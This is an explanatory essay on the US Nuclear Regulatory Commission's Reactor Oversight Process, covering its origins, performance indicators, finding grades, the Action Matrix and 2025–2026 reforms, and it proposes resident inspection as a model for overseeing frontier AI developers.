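# The US Reactor Oversight Process and resident inspectors as a model for overseeing AI developers

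## What is the Reactor Oversight Process, and why was it created?

The Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programme for inspecting, measuring and assessing the country's operating nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and regulates civilian uses of radioactive material. It introduced the ROP at all commercial plants on 2 April 2000, replacing periodic report cards that the industry, the public and Congress had complained about. Under the ROP, plant owners report a set of safety numbers every quarter, NRC inspectors look for problems that the numbers don't show, and a published table sets out how the agency will respond to bad results.

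### Licensing a plant and overseeing it

The NRC writes the requirements for designing, building and operating nuclear reactors, but does not run any itself. A company needs an operating licence from the agency to run a reactor, and the people at the controls need individual licences. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight* (2000), a guide for the general public, each plant also has its own technical specifications, binding rules meant to ensure that the right combination of safety equipment is available to shut the reactor down safely in an accident. If a company doesn't meet the requirements, the NRC can demand immediate action, up to closing the plant.

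The licence leaves the main responsibility for safety with the company, which the NRC calls the licensee. Callan (1998), then the agency's chief executive, wrote in *Status of the Integrated Review of the NRC Assessment Process* that continued safe operation depends on the licensee's own programmes, which the NRC requires by rule and checks through its oversight.

A licensing decision settles whether a particular design, with particular equipment and staff, is acceptable. Oversight then checks whether the company is still running the plant that the NRC approved. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the NRC presumed a plant was safe if it stayed within its approved design and followed the regulations. After findings at some plants, the agency was no longer confident that all of them did, and it was requiring the licensees of all 110 licensed plants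 to certify that theirs still matched the approved design.

### Report cards and the Watch List

The NRC's first attempt at rating plants used letter grades. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Reactor Oversight Process*, a commentary for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, that the scale ran only from A to C, C meant "acceptable", and the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had B's shortly before its meltdown in 1979. One lesson officials drew from the accident was that every licensee should face a periodic, intensive and open review. This review became the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP).

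Under SALP, NRC staff from the regional offices and headquarters reviewed each plant every 12 to 24 months. They scored it from 1 to 3 in seven broad areas, later cut to four (operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support), and wrote a narrative to go with the scores. The worst score, 3, still meant acceptable performance. Lochbaum points out that a plant could in principle have melted down and received no worse than a 3.

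Alongside the scores, the NRC developed a second system. After the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater supply in 1985, senior NRC managers began meeting to identify plants that worried them, and these went on a public Watch List. According to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), the heads of the regional offices could veto the panel's decisions, and when they did, the outcome might not fit the data on the plant. Being listed drew investors' attention, and a listed plant usually shut down for one to two years to fix its problems, which could cost $250 million to $500 million in the money of the time.

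At a public meeting in November 1997, participants told NRC staff that the list was out of date, misled the public and was open to political pressure, and that a listed company had no chance to respond or ask for a hearing, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary on Integrated Review of Assessment* (1997). GAO, the congressional auditor, instead thought the NRC had been too soft. At some plants the NRC had not forced the owners to fix long-standing problems, and conditions had got worse. GAO counted 14 plants on the list in 1997 and found that 37 per cent of the nation's plants had been on it at some point in the previous 11 years, many of them for years at a stretch. Dresden, in Illinois, spent nearly eight of SALP's last ten years on the list, by Lochbaum's count.

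The list also missed plants. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen found that 10 unlisted plants had performance indicators similar to those of listed ones, according to a passage of the GAO report that appears in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Effects of Nuclear Non-Regulation; Including Fire Protection* (2013).

The "too harsh" and "too lenient" criticisms had a common source. No written rule connected the evidence about a plant to its place on the Watch List, or its place on the list to what the NRC would do next. As a result, owners could not predict what would trigger a listing, and a plant's neighbours could not tell what a listing would achieve. Callan acknowledged in 1998 that neither the public nor the industry understood SALP scores and Watch List designations well. Consistency between regions was a stated aim when NRC staff proposed SALP in 1980, but critics were still complaining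 of inconsistency between regions in the late 1990s.

GAO itself described the industry's overall safety performance as good and improving, although some plants were chronically poor performers. This helps explain why the reform that followed set out to cut unnecessary burden on well-run plants as well as to catch bad ones sooner.

### The 1999 redesign

In March 1998 Callan proposed the NRC staff's first replacement, which would grade every negative inspection issue, add up the grades by category and colour each category green, yellow or red. The Commission (the small panel of appointees who head the agency) objected to the numerical scoring, the colours, and the way enforcement seemed to drive the assessment. Meanwhile the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had drafted a rival scheme. It began with the physical barriers that hold radioactive material in, identified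 what could threaten them, and relied on objective indicators with fixed thresholds. In the autumn of 1998 the staff held a four-day public workshop and started again with a design closer to the industry's.

The result, *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Travers, 1999), went to the Commission on 8 January 1999 as SECY-99-007. In it Travers, Callan's successor, named three faults in the existing system: it did not always focus on the most important safety issues, its parts duplicated each other, and it was overly subjective, so outsiders sometimes could not follow or predict what the NRC did.

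His staff's remedy was to start from the agency's mission. They asked what a plant has to get right to keep the public safe, what could be measured to tell whether it was doing so, and where those measurements would be enough. Inspectors would cover what the indicators didn't measure adequately, so the more completely an indicator covered a subject, the less inspection that subject would get. Crossing a threshold would have the same safety significance whether an indicator or an inspection result showed it, so that the NRC could put both into a single table and use it to determine its response.

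Fines lost most of their role under the Reactor Oversight Process because they had often come long after the violation and were far smaller than the cost of repairs. Travers's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)* (1999) replaces them with the table of responses as the normal incentive to improve. The NRC kept fines mainly for violations with actual safety consequences, wilful violations (including retaliation against workers), and conduct that could prevent it from seeing problems, such as withholding required information.

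Travers acknowledged the proposal's weaknesses. His staff tested the proposed indicators on past data from plants that the NRC had already judged superior, average, declining or poor. The indicators could generally tell a poor plant from a superior one, but did less well in the middle of the range. Some plants had been rated poor because of design problems that no indicator measured. Staff would also still have to use judgement, because plants are complicated and differ from one another.

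Under the new rules, fifty minor lapses at a plant would not add up to a serious one. People who commented on the proposal worried that so many minor lapses could be a precursor of something worse, and NRC researchers had begun to study whether they could calculate the combined risk. In June 1999 the Commission approved the overall design and told the staff to stop that research, but asked them to make sure the process could deal with the breakdown of a whole programme, such as a plant's system for correcting faults.

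The NRC took the core of the ROP from the industry's trade association, which invites suspicion. But Lochbaum, who mocked every earlier system, called the ROP the second-best thing the NRC had done in four decades. His organisation also had a seat on the panel that evaluated the six-month trial at 13 reactors in 1999. The Commission had already agreed, in April 1999, to abolish the Watch List and stop singling out superior plants for recognition (Vietti-Cook, 1999, *Staff Requirements*).

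### Three areas and seven cornerstones

The ROP divides a plant's performance into three strategic areas and, within them, seven "cornerstones". Each cornerstone has its own indicators and inspections.

| Strategic area | Cornerstone | An example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating events | An unplanned reactor shutdown |
| Reactor safety | Mitigating systems | Whether emergency power is available when needed |
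| Reactor safety | Barrier integrity | Leaks from the reactor's cooling system |
| Reactor safety | Emergency preparedness | How well plant staff perform in emergency drills |
| Radiation safety | Public radiation safety | A radioactive release large enough to require a report |
| Radiation safety | Occupational radiation safety | A worker's uncontrolled exposure above 10 per cent of the legal limit |
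| Safeguards | Security (originally "physical protection") | Whether intrusion alarms work |

The four reactor-safety cornerstones follow the stages of an accident. Something disrupts the plant, the systems that should bring it back under control fail, and then the barriers fail one after another: the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system's piping and vessel, and the containment building. After that, only the emergency plan remains. Because the NRC monitors each stage separately, it can respond to a faulty emergency generator even in a year when the plant never needed it.

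Three further subjects run across all seven cornerstones: human performance, the company's ability to find and fix its own problems, and a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees feel free to raise safety concerns. Travers expected to infer these from the cornerstone results, reasoning that bad management eventually leads to bad numbers or findings. In May 2000 the Commission went further and told staff to show a clear link to significant findings or worsening indicators before acting on concerns about these subjects. This is probably the most debatable assumption in the original design, because the regulator has to wait until a weakness in the organisation has affected the equipment. The NRC revised the process in 2006 to deal more fully with safety culture.

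After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC moved security into a separate assessment to keep sensitive details from the public. It merged the two assessments again in July 2012 because it had come to think that keeping them separate could prevent it from seeing a plant's performance as a whole. The framework has otherwise lasted. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), NRC staff re-examined the framework and concluded that its three areas and seven cornerstones were still valid, but proposed large changes to the inspections under them.

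### An ordinary quarter

The ROP has four parts: indicators, inspections, graded findings and prescribed responses. They connect as follows in an invented but ordinary case at a well-run plant with two reactors, from April to June.

NRC resident inspectors, who are based permanently at the plant, carry out the baseline inspection, the minimum that every site receives regardless of its record. Specialists from the regional office come in to inspect some subjects. By King's figures, the baseline took about 2,165 hours per site in 2000, or roughly 540 a quarter. Inspectors use this time to examine subjects that no indicator covers well, check that the company's reported numbers are accurate, and assess whether the company catches its own mistakes.

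In May an inspector notices that a maintenance crew skipped a step while testing an emergency generator. The generator works, and a first screening shows no significant increase in the risk of an accident, so the finding gets the lowest of four colour grades, Green. The lapse goes into a public inspection report, and the NRC takes no formal enforcement action. The company has to enter the lapse in its corrective action programme, the system it uses to log, rank and fix problems, and inspectors may return to check whether it did.

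One of the two reactors also shut down unexpectedly in June. After the quarter ends, the company includes that shutdown in the figures it sends to the NRC, and the indicator stays Green. Lochbaum notes that the same indicator moved to White, the next grade, at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey after a fourth unplanned shutdown in the spring of 2016. NRC staff review the figures and post them online. The resident inspectors and the regional office then look at the indicators and findings together. Because everything is Green, the baseline inspection continues unchanged under the Action Matrix, the table that links results to responses. A White result would have led to an extra inspection to examine its cause.

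The plant's owner could have predicted that outcome from the published rules, which no owner could do with the Watch List. But an all-Green quarter is only modest evidence that a plant is safe. Travers warned at the outset that a few events with real risk would continue to happen at plants whose results had given little or no sign of decline.

Nobody reconsidered the plant's licence during those three months, and the comparison with artificial intelligence is based on this difference between licensing a plant and overseeing how it is run. Testing a finished AI model before its release resembles licensing, because evaluators examine one product at one moment. The test reveals little about how a frontier AI developer (a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability) behaves between releases: whether its staff follow their own safeguards while training the next model,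 how they use that model inside the company before its public release, and whether an engineer who spots a problem feels able to report it. The ROP is a government's attempt, now more than 25 years old, to monitor that kind of conduct at companies that run nuclear plants.

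## How do plant measurements and inspection findings get their colours?

Each colour in the ROP is based on either a number that the plant's owner reports or a problem found at the plant. To colour a number, NRC staff only have to compare it with published thresholds. A problem takes longer, because they have to decide whether the company was at fault, whether the fault is worth recording, and how much danger it added.

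### The numbers that companies report

Each company calculates its own performance indicators and sends them to the NRC within 21 days of the end of each quarter. The agency originally wanted them within 14 days, but companies asked for more time during the 1999 trial to get the data right. Companies calculate the indicators using a guideline that the Nuclear Energy Institute publishes. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, the institute and the agency produced the guideline jointly.

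NRC inspectors check samples of the data that companies report. King writes that these checks have led to very few violations since 2000, mostly over how companies validated or reported data, and that very few of those violations changed the NRC's response to a plant. He was arguing for ending the separate checking procedure, which the Commission has since agreed to fold into other inspections. Still, the record suggests that companies mostly report accurately.

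The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) covers twelve kinds of public indicator. One of them uses core damage frequency, the estimated number of times a year that a given reactor's fuel would suffer severe damage.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | over 3 | over 6 | over 25 |
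| Initiating events | Unplanned shutdowns with complications, in a year | over 1 | none | none |
| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes of more than 20%, per 7,000 hours | over 6 | none | none |
| Mitigating systems | Failures that could have disabled a safety function, in a year | over 5 or 6, by reactor type | none | none |
| Mitigating systems | Core damage frequency added by poor reliability or availability, for each of five systems | over 1 in a million | over 10 in a million | over 100 in a million |
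| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity of the cooling water, as a share of the plant's limit | over 50% | over 100% | none |
| Barrier integrity | Leakage of cooling water, as a share of the plant's limit | over 50% | over 100% | none |
| Emergency preparedness | Key tasks done correctly and on time in drills and real events | under 90% | under 70% | none |
| Emergency preparedness | Key emergency staff who took part in a drill or real event in the last two years | under 80% | under 60% | none |
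| Emergency preparedness | Emergency facilities or equipment out of action for over a week with no substitute, in a quarter | 1 or more | 3 or more | none |
| Occupational radiation safety | Lapses in controlling high-radiation areas, plus unintended exposures, in a year | over 2 | over 5 | none |
| Public radiation safety | Releases above set dose levels, in a year | over 1 | over 3 | none |

There is also a security indicator, but the NRC keeps its description and results from the public in case they help an attacker.

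The formula for the first row is:

value = unplanned shutdowns in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours of operation in the same quarters

The 7,000 hours represent a year in which the reactor ran about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a reactor ran for 8,000 hours and had four unplanned shutdowns. Its value is 4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 3.5, which is White. Three shutdowns would have given 2.6, which is Green. A reactor that ran for 4,000 hours would reach 3.5 with two shutdowns.

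At 8,000 hours, Yellow requires seven shutdowns and Red requires 29, which is one every 12 or 13 days. It's hard to imagine an owner restarting a reactor that often, so the Red threshold for this indicator is probably theoretical.

### Choosing the thresholds

A White result for unplanned shutdowns mainly means that the plant had unusually many of them compared with other plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute supplied the highest value each plant had recorded, and an NRC task group set the threshold between Green and White at a round number that kept about 95 per cent of plants in Green.

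For Yellow and Red, the group used probabilistic risk assessment models, which combine the chances of equipment failures and human errors at a plant to estimate how often an accident would occur. The group entered increasingly high shutdown rates into a sample of these models. The rate that raised core damage frequency by 10 in a million per year became the Yellow threshold, and the rate that raised it by 100 in a million per year became the Red threshold. For some other indicators, even large changes barely affected the models' estimates, so the group had to set thresholds another way.

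The cooling-water thresholds are 50 and 100 per cent of the limit in the plant's technical specifications. A panel of NRC and industry experts agreed on the radiation thresholds after reviewing past events. Nobody had usable data on how many emergency staff took part in drills, so NRC staff proposed a threshold of 80 per cent and the industry accepted it. Some inspectors thought this was too lenient to be meaningful.

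The threshold for drill performance is less scientific than it looks. NRC staff reviewed exercise reports from 1994 to 1997 and assumed that plant staff had done every task correctly unless an inspector had recorded a problem. They counted 51 failures in about 1,410 tasks, a success rate of 96 per cent. They then took the square root of the average success rate, which they gave as 9.7, and treated it as the standard deviation in percentage points. To set the threshold, they subtracted this from 96 and rounded the result up to 90.

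The square root of a percentage isn't its standard deviation. The same method would have given a standard deviation of 98 points if the rate had been written as 0.96 instead of 96. The usual formula gives just under 2 points for the 120 or so tasks that the NRC expected a plant to perform in two years. The NRC concedes that the calculation lacked rigour. Experts from the agency, the states and the industry also backed 90 per cent as a high but workable standard, which is a better reason for using it than the calculation.

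NRC staff tested the indicator for releases of radioactive material on past data from six good performers and eleven poor ones. None of the good performers reached White, and four of the poor ones did. A White result was therefore a fairly reliable sign of a poor performer, but most of the poor performers stayed Green.

### Ways to improve a number

Any published threshold gives a company a reason to stay on the right side of it, and the NRC worried about this from the start. If a plant's staff get 44 of 50 drill tasks right, the figure is 88 per cent and the indicator is White. If the company then schedules more drills and its staff get all of the next 20 tasks right, the figure rises to 91 per cent and the indicator returns to Green.

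Some NRC staff wanted to limit how many tasks could count. The agency decided against a limit because it wanted plants with poor results to practise more. It added the participation indicator partly to prevent a company from coaching one strong team and using it for every drill. A drill counts towards participation only if its results also count towards the success rate.

The indicator for unplanned shutdowns has a more serious problem, because it includes shutdowns that operators start by hand. Some industry representatives argued that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor in an emergency if doing so would count against the plant. The NRC tested a replacement for six months, found that it would probably miss some shutdowns that the existing indicator catches, and kept the original. That choice was defensible, but it left operators with the same incentive to hesitate.

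### From a problem to a finding

Suppose an inspector finds that an emergency generator won't start because a mechanic put a fuel valve back incorrectly 30 days earlier. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), this starts as an "issue of concern", meaning an observation that might affect safety or security and may need more work.

The inspector next decides whether the problem is a performance deficiency, meaning that the company failed to meet a legal requirement or one of its own standards and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. The misplaced valve qualifies, but a hidden manufacturing defect that nobody at the plant could have known about would not, even if it disabled the generator for just as long. The colour therefore measures only the part of the plant's risk that comes from the company's lapses.

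The NRC considers the company's own standards as well as the law, so breaking a company procedure can lead to a finding even where no regulation covers the subject. The NRC can call it a violation only if the company broke a legally binding requirement.

The inspector then screens out minor deficiencies. These don't routinely appear in inspection reports, though the company has to correct every violation, minor or not. Anything more than minor becomes a finding. The generator problem is clearly more than minor, because the plant lost equipment it would need in an accident.

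The NRC can drop an issue if it is hard to tell what the plant's licence requires, settling the question would take a lot of staff time, and the issue could not be rated worse than Green. Managers review open issues every week to decide which ones to drop. They are supposed to do this only when the NRC itself sees some ambiguity, not just because the company disagrees.

For each remaining finding, the inspector records the facts, identifies the cornerstone it affects and answers a set of screening questions. Depending on the answers, the finding is either rated Green or goes on to a detailed risk evaluation.

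### How much risk did the fault add?

This simplified example uses invented figures. Suppose the plant loses grid power once in 20 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start once in 50 attempts. If both are unavailable, the operators fail one time in 20 to restore power before the fuel overheats.

With both generators working, the estimated frequency of core damage from this sequence is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in a million a year. With one generator broken, only the other has to fail, so the frequency is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 50 in a million a year. The fault has added about 49 in a million a year. A real assessment adds up many such sequences and allows for causes that could disable both generators at once.

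The fault only lasted 30 days, so the added risk is 49 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 4 in a million. NRC staff compare that with these bands:

| Colour | Added core damage frequency, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Green | less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million |
| Red | more than 100 in a million |

The generator finding is White. The same mistake would have been Green if somebody had noticed the valve after a week, and Yellow if it had taken eleven weeks. A finding's colour depends on how quickly the plant discovers the mistake as well as how bad it is.

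The NRC gives these bands for its indicators, and Travers's 1999 design was meant to give each colour the same safety significance for findings as for indicators. But when staff tested the White threshold for shutdowns in their sample of risk models, they confirmed only that it added less than 10 in a million to the risk. So at the bottom of the scale, an indicator can be Green at a level of added risk that would make a finding White.

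The NRC acknowledges that it has no clear numerical definition of unacceptable risk, so it based the colour bands on its guidelines for companies that want to change a plant permanently. Under certain conditions, those guidelines may allow an increase in risk of 1 to 10 in a million, but not a larger one. Staff applied the same figures to lapses because they reasoned that a lapse nobody corrected would amount to a permanent change. They set limits ten times lower for the chance of a large, early release of radioactive material, which is much more dangerous to the public than damaged fuel inside an intact containment building.

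When the estimate is worse than Green, a panel of NRC officials sets a preliminary colour under the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026). The company can then make its case in writing or at a meeting before the NRC issues a final colour in a letter. The NRC has a separate procedure for appeals.

A single assumption can change a finding's colour. In the generator case, the company might argue that its operators are better at restoring power than the NRC assumed, and would fail only once in 100 attempts. If the NRC agreed, the added risk would fall to about 0.8 in a million, and the finding would become Green. Numbers make this argument easier to follow than one over a SALP score, but staff still have to judge how well people would perform in an emergency that has never happened at the plant.

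### Grading without a risk model

A core damage model can't measure how serious a worker's unplanned radiation dose, a gap in a perimeter fence or a late warning to local officials is. For these, the NRC describes kinds of failure in advance and gives each a level of seriousness, and staff match what happened to the descriptions. An AI regulator would have to start with something similar, because no accepted model estimates how often a frontier AI developer would cause a disaster.

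The NRC has identified the emergency-planning functions that matter most to public safety. The drill indicator measures three such tasks: classifying the emergency correctly, notifying the authorities, and recommending what the public should do. For a finding, staff ask which function the failure affected and whether the plant could still perform it. They can then grade a mistake that delays an evacuation warning differently from a mistake in a minor procedure, without calculating the probability that either would hurt anyone.

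Radiation findings rely more on measured doses, legal limits and whether the plant's controls worked. Until August 2026, an occupational radiation finding could be worse than Green even if no worker had exceeded a limit. A substantial potential for overexposure was enough, as was a compromised ability to assess the dose somebody had received. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) removed both as reasons for a worse-than-Green grade. They are now used only to establish that a deficiency is more than minor.

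The same notice removed the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" from the grading process, as part of the NRC's response to a presidential order on reforming the agency. Previously, a company could receive a finding for exposing workers to avoidable radiation even if doses stayed within the limits.

The colour of a security finding depends on how far the failure weakened the plant's defences. The NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) refers to a "design basis threat", the type of attack that a plant must be able to defeat. A broken sensor matters more if the guards' plan depends on it. Outsiders have less opportunity to check these judgements than those about reactor safety. Even the guide for grading cybersecurity findings was restricted until May 2026, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-021* (2026).

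Such grades can work without a risk model as long as people agree on which functions matter and what losing them looks like. But they are easier to change for reasons unrelated to safety. If the NRC moves a type of radiation failure from White to Green, the plant's record improves without any change in its conduct. King acknowledges that some of the long fall in worse-than-Green findings came from revised security thresholds.

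None of the public emergency and radiation indicators has a Red band, the top of the scale, because the NRC found no risk basis for requiring a plant to shut down at a particular score. Staff preferred to rely on inspectors to identify emergency planning failures that serious.

### The dispute over minor issues

Screening for minor issues was the least objective step in the process. Until 2026, inspectors used general questions and a long list of examples to decide whether a deficiency was more than minor, and they could reach different answers on similar facts. King reports that differences between the NRC's regions in the number of Green findings peaked in 2013. Guidance and training in 2015 narrowed these differences, but the training was given only once and its effect faded as inspectors left. The same complaint recurred in surveys and evaluations from 2015 to 2023.

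From 2015 to 2020, Green findings that inspectors identified fell much more steeply than those that became obvious through a shutdown or broken equipment, and they rose more steeply afterwards. Plants getting better and then worse should have affected both similarly. The pandemic complicates the comparison because it disrupted inspections in 2020, but changes in how inspectors read the threshold probably caused at least part of the swing.

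King proposed replacing the old questions with a test of "actual impact" for each cornerstone. A mistake would be more than minor if it caused an unplanned shutdown, but not if it only might make one more likely. A mistake affecting a safety system would have to leave it inoperable or unavailable, and a reduced safety margin would count only if it put the system's ability to work in doubt. In security, the failure would have to affect the plant's ability to respond to an attack or seriously compromise its access controls. Staff had considered options ranging from no change to abolishing Green findings.

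The Commission approved the new criteria on 25 March 2026, and the revised screening took effect on 18 May. According to *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the change limits NRC staff's review of low-risk issues and may affect how quickly those issues can leave the grading process.

Under the old questions, the plant received a Green finding when its maintenance crew skipped a step while testing a working generator. Under the new questions, the lapse would probably be minor, unless the missing step meant that the generator could no longer be assumed to start. The company would still have to correct any violation, but the public would usually not hear of it.

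Some NRC staff objected before the proposal reached the Commission. King's paper had a "non-concurrence" attached, a formal record of disagreement with the new screening. The NRC has not published the text of the non-concurrence, but the sign-off sheet shows that the signatory for Region III, one of the agency's four regional offices, did not concur.

In his vote, *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell refers to a differing staff view, probably the same one, which objected to combining the new screening with King's proposal to end the regular team inspection of how each company finds and fixes its problems. With both changes, many small lapses would appear only in the company's own corrective action programme, and the NRC would no longer routinely send a team from outside the plant to examine it. The dissenting staff feared that problems would go unnoticed until they became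 serious.

Crowell voted for the new screening because years of clarifications, surveys and training had failed to make the old one consistent, but he wanted to keep the team inspection. The Commission kept it but scheduled it every three years instead of two, assigned two fewer inspectors, and confined it to the corrective action programme. A second NRC commissioner wrote that the new screening should not weaken oversight "provided that licensees are effective in resolving non-compliances", which is what the team inspection is meant to check.

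That compromise deals with the combination of the two changes, but the threshold is still higher. King's own list of drawbacks includes the possibility that fewer Green findings will affect how the NRC assesses subjects that run across all the cornerstones, such as human performance. Under the original design, the NRC inferred an organisation's weaknesses from its results, so recording fewer results gives it less evidence.

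The new criteria will probably make inspectors more consistent. Whether that is worth the loss of early warnings depends on how often small lapses lead to large ones, and the Commission ended its staff's research on their combined risk in 1999. Crowell asked for a first evaluation of the new threshold by the end of 2027. The staff's review of the changes has a target date of December 2028.

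## How does the regulator's response escalate?

The Action Matrix places each reactor in one of five columns according to its colours. The column determines how much extra inspection the reactor gets, how senior an NRC official deals with its owner, and how the agency involves the public. Regional staff review the results every quarter, but a reactor can change column between reviews once the NRC has given a finding its final colour. The current rules are in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (Inspection Manual Chapter 0305), issued on 14 May 2026.

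| Column | What puts a plant there | Extra inspection | Who meets the company about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All results Green, apart from White findings that the company identified itself | None | Nobody |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any number of other White results | Procedure 95001 | A branch chief or division director |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow | Procedure 95002 | The head of the regional office |
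| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Procedure 95003 | The executive director for operations, who heads the NRC's staff, and the Commission |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer trusts the company to run the plant safely | Oversight under the process for shut-down plants | The executive director and the Commission |

### From Column 1 to Column 4

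In Column 1, the company fixes its own problems and the NRC does only the baseline inspection. The agency still sends every plant a public assessment letter each year, with an inspection plan for the next two years, and gives local people a way to ask questions. For a plant in Column 1 or 2, this can be as informal as an open house or a poster session.

In Column 2, the company has to work out why the White result occurred. If it has several White results under the same cornerstone, it also has to examine them together. Inspectors use procedure 95001 to review the company's explanation and its repairs, and the meeting that follows can be held by conference call.

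A company in Column 3 must also consider whether its safety culture caused the problem or contributed much to it. Under procedure 95002, inspectors make their own assessment of the safety culture and of how far the problem extends. If they find a weakness in the culture that the company missed, the NRC may ask for an assessment by people not responsible for the areas concerned. The head of the regional office then discusses the results with the company, normally at a public meeting. If the company has been in Column 3 for three years, the Commission may invite it to explain itself.

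In Column 4 the NRC expects an improvement plan for the whole plant, a safety-culture assessment by outsiders, and a meeting with the Commission, usually within six months. Under Procedure 95003, the NRC examines how broad and deep the plant's problems are and makes its own assessment of the plant's safety culture. Inspectors can begin sampling before the company finishes its evaluations, so officials can decide early whether the plant should keep running.

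After that inspection, the NRC must issue a Confirmatory Action Letter listing what the company must do to leave the column. Stronger actions, including a formal demand for information, an order, or a shutdown, are optional. But every quarter, staff must consider whether the plant needs stronger action and record their decision.

The public learns less about security. In its published letters, the NRC discloses only that a plant has at least one security result worse than Green, not how many it has or their colours. The agency notifies state governors when a security problem moves a plant to Column 2, and from Column 3 it also notifies Congress and the Department of Homeland Security.

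### Shutting a plant down

The NRC places a plant in Column 5 when the agency lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public. No combination of colours puts a plant there. The NRC's examples include several serious violations of the licence, repeated discoveries that the plant doesn't match its approved design, and managers who keep failing to stop significant problems from recurring. A plant would normally go through Column 4 and a 95003 inspection first, though the rules don't require it. Once the NRC judges performance unacceptable, it issues a shutdown order.

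A separate process, named after Inspection Manual Chapter 0350, covers plants that are already shut down, or about to be, because of serious performance problems. Four conditions have to hold:

- The plant is in Column 4 or 5, or has had a significant event.
- It is shut down, or the company has committed to shutting it down.
- A regulatory hold, such as an NRC order, is in force.
- NRC managers decide to use the process.

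A special panel then takes over from the normal assessment. It works through a restart checklist and holds regular public meetings, and the plant stays shut until the head of the regional office authorises a restart in writing. A company that closes its plant voluntarily can enter this process without the NRC declaring its performance unacceptable. The Davis-Besse plant spent about three years in this process after workers found severe corrosion on the lid of the reactor vessel.

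### White results no longer add up

Until the end of 2015, two White results in the same cornerstone put a plant in Column 3. The Perry plant in Ohio went there in 2011 because of one White finding and one White indicator, both in occupational radiation safety. The NRC then changed its definition of a degraded cornerstone, and by 2025 a plant needed three Whites in the same strategic area. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045, 2025) proposed abolishing that rule too. The Commission agreed in a memorandum of 26 January 2026, so a plant with nothing worse than White now stays in Column 2 however many Whites it has.

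The staff argued that the response to each White result should match that result's own low significance, just as Greens don't add up to a White. Procedure 95001 already allows more inspection when there are several Whites. Since 2015, no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating Whites.

*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* drew the opposite conclusion from the same record. Crowell reasoned that if no plant had collected enough Whites to trigger the rule in ten years, the rule might be working. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* called the change premature because other reforms would also reduce the number of Whites, and three Whites might then be a better sign of decline.

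Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, supported the staff. He wrote that the ROP "was not designed to be a predictive program", and he trusted resident inspectors to notice a decline and tell the company's managers. Wright (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, also approved the change. The fifth commissioner, Weaver, approved the whole paper, including the change, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026). The vote was therefore three to two in favor of the change.

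The ten-year record can't show whether the rule deterred anybody. It does weaken the efficiency argument for dropping the rule, because a rule that no plant triggers adds almost no inspection work. The NRC gave up an automatic 95002 inspection, with its independent look at safety culture, for a company that keeps getting Whites. The staff acknowledged this loss and suggested that the NRC could carry out a different inspection, or make an exception to the table, if a plant seemed to need it, though someone would now have to decide to do so.

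### Credit for finding your own mistakes

The Commission also stopped counting White findings that a company's own staff identify. In the earlier example of a misplaced fuel valve, an NRC inspector found the fault, so the plant would go to Column 2. If the company's staff had found it, the finding would still be White, but the plant would stay in Column 1. The NRC would check the repair during its routine inspection of how the company solves problems, which takes less effort than procedure 95001.

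The aim is to reward companies for looking for hidden faults before they need the equipment. NRC staff estimated that about 20 per cent of the White findings from 2015 to 2024 might have qualified, although old inspection reports don't always show who found the problem.

The staff's paper also includes objections. Companies already have a duty to find their own problems, so they may not need a reward for it. A plant in decline could look healthy if its own employees identified most of its White findings. Inspectors might also spend time arguing with companies over who deserves the credit, so the Commission told the staff to define "licensee-identified" clearly. Under Chapter 0305, a problem doesn't count as licensee-identified if it becomes obvious by itself, for example when equipment breaks. It's harder to decide who found the problem with the valve if an inspector asked about the generator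 and a mechanic then went to look.

The credit also makes the line between White and Yellow more important. A company that finds its own fault stays in Column 1 if the NRC grades the fault White, but moves to Column 3 if the grade is Yellow. The company therefore has a strong reason to contest the assumptions behind a Yellow grade, and less reason to welcome the discovery of a more serious fault.

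The NRC can make an exception for an old design error and leave it out of the matrix, even if it is rated Yellow or Red. The company must have found the error through a voluntary review, routine checks must have been unlikely to catch it, and it must not reflect how the company works now. Inspectors still examine the causes and the repair.

### Returning to Column 1

A finding counts against a plant until the company has met every objective of the supplemental inspection. If the company falls short, the NRC schedules another inspection. Until 2023, a finding also had to stay in the matrix for at least four quarters, even if the company satisfied the inspectors sooner.

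Similarly, a company with a White indicator for emergency drills could run extra drills until the indicator returned to Green. The NRC would then open a "parallel" White finding, which would keep the plant in Column 2 until the inspection was complete.

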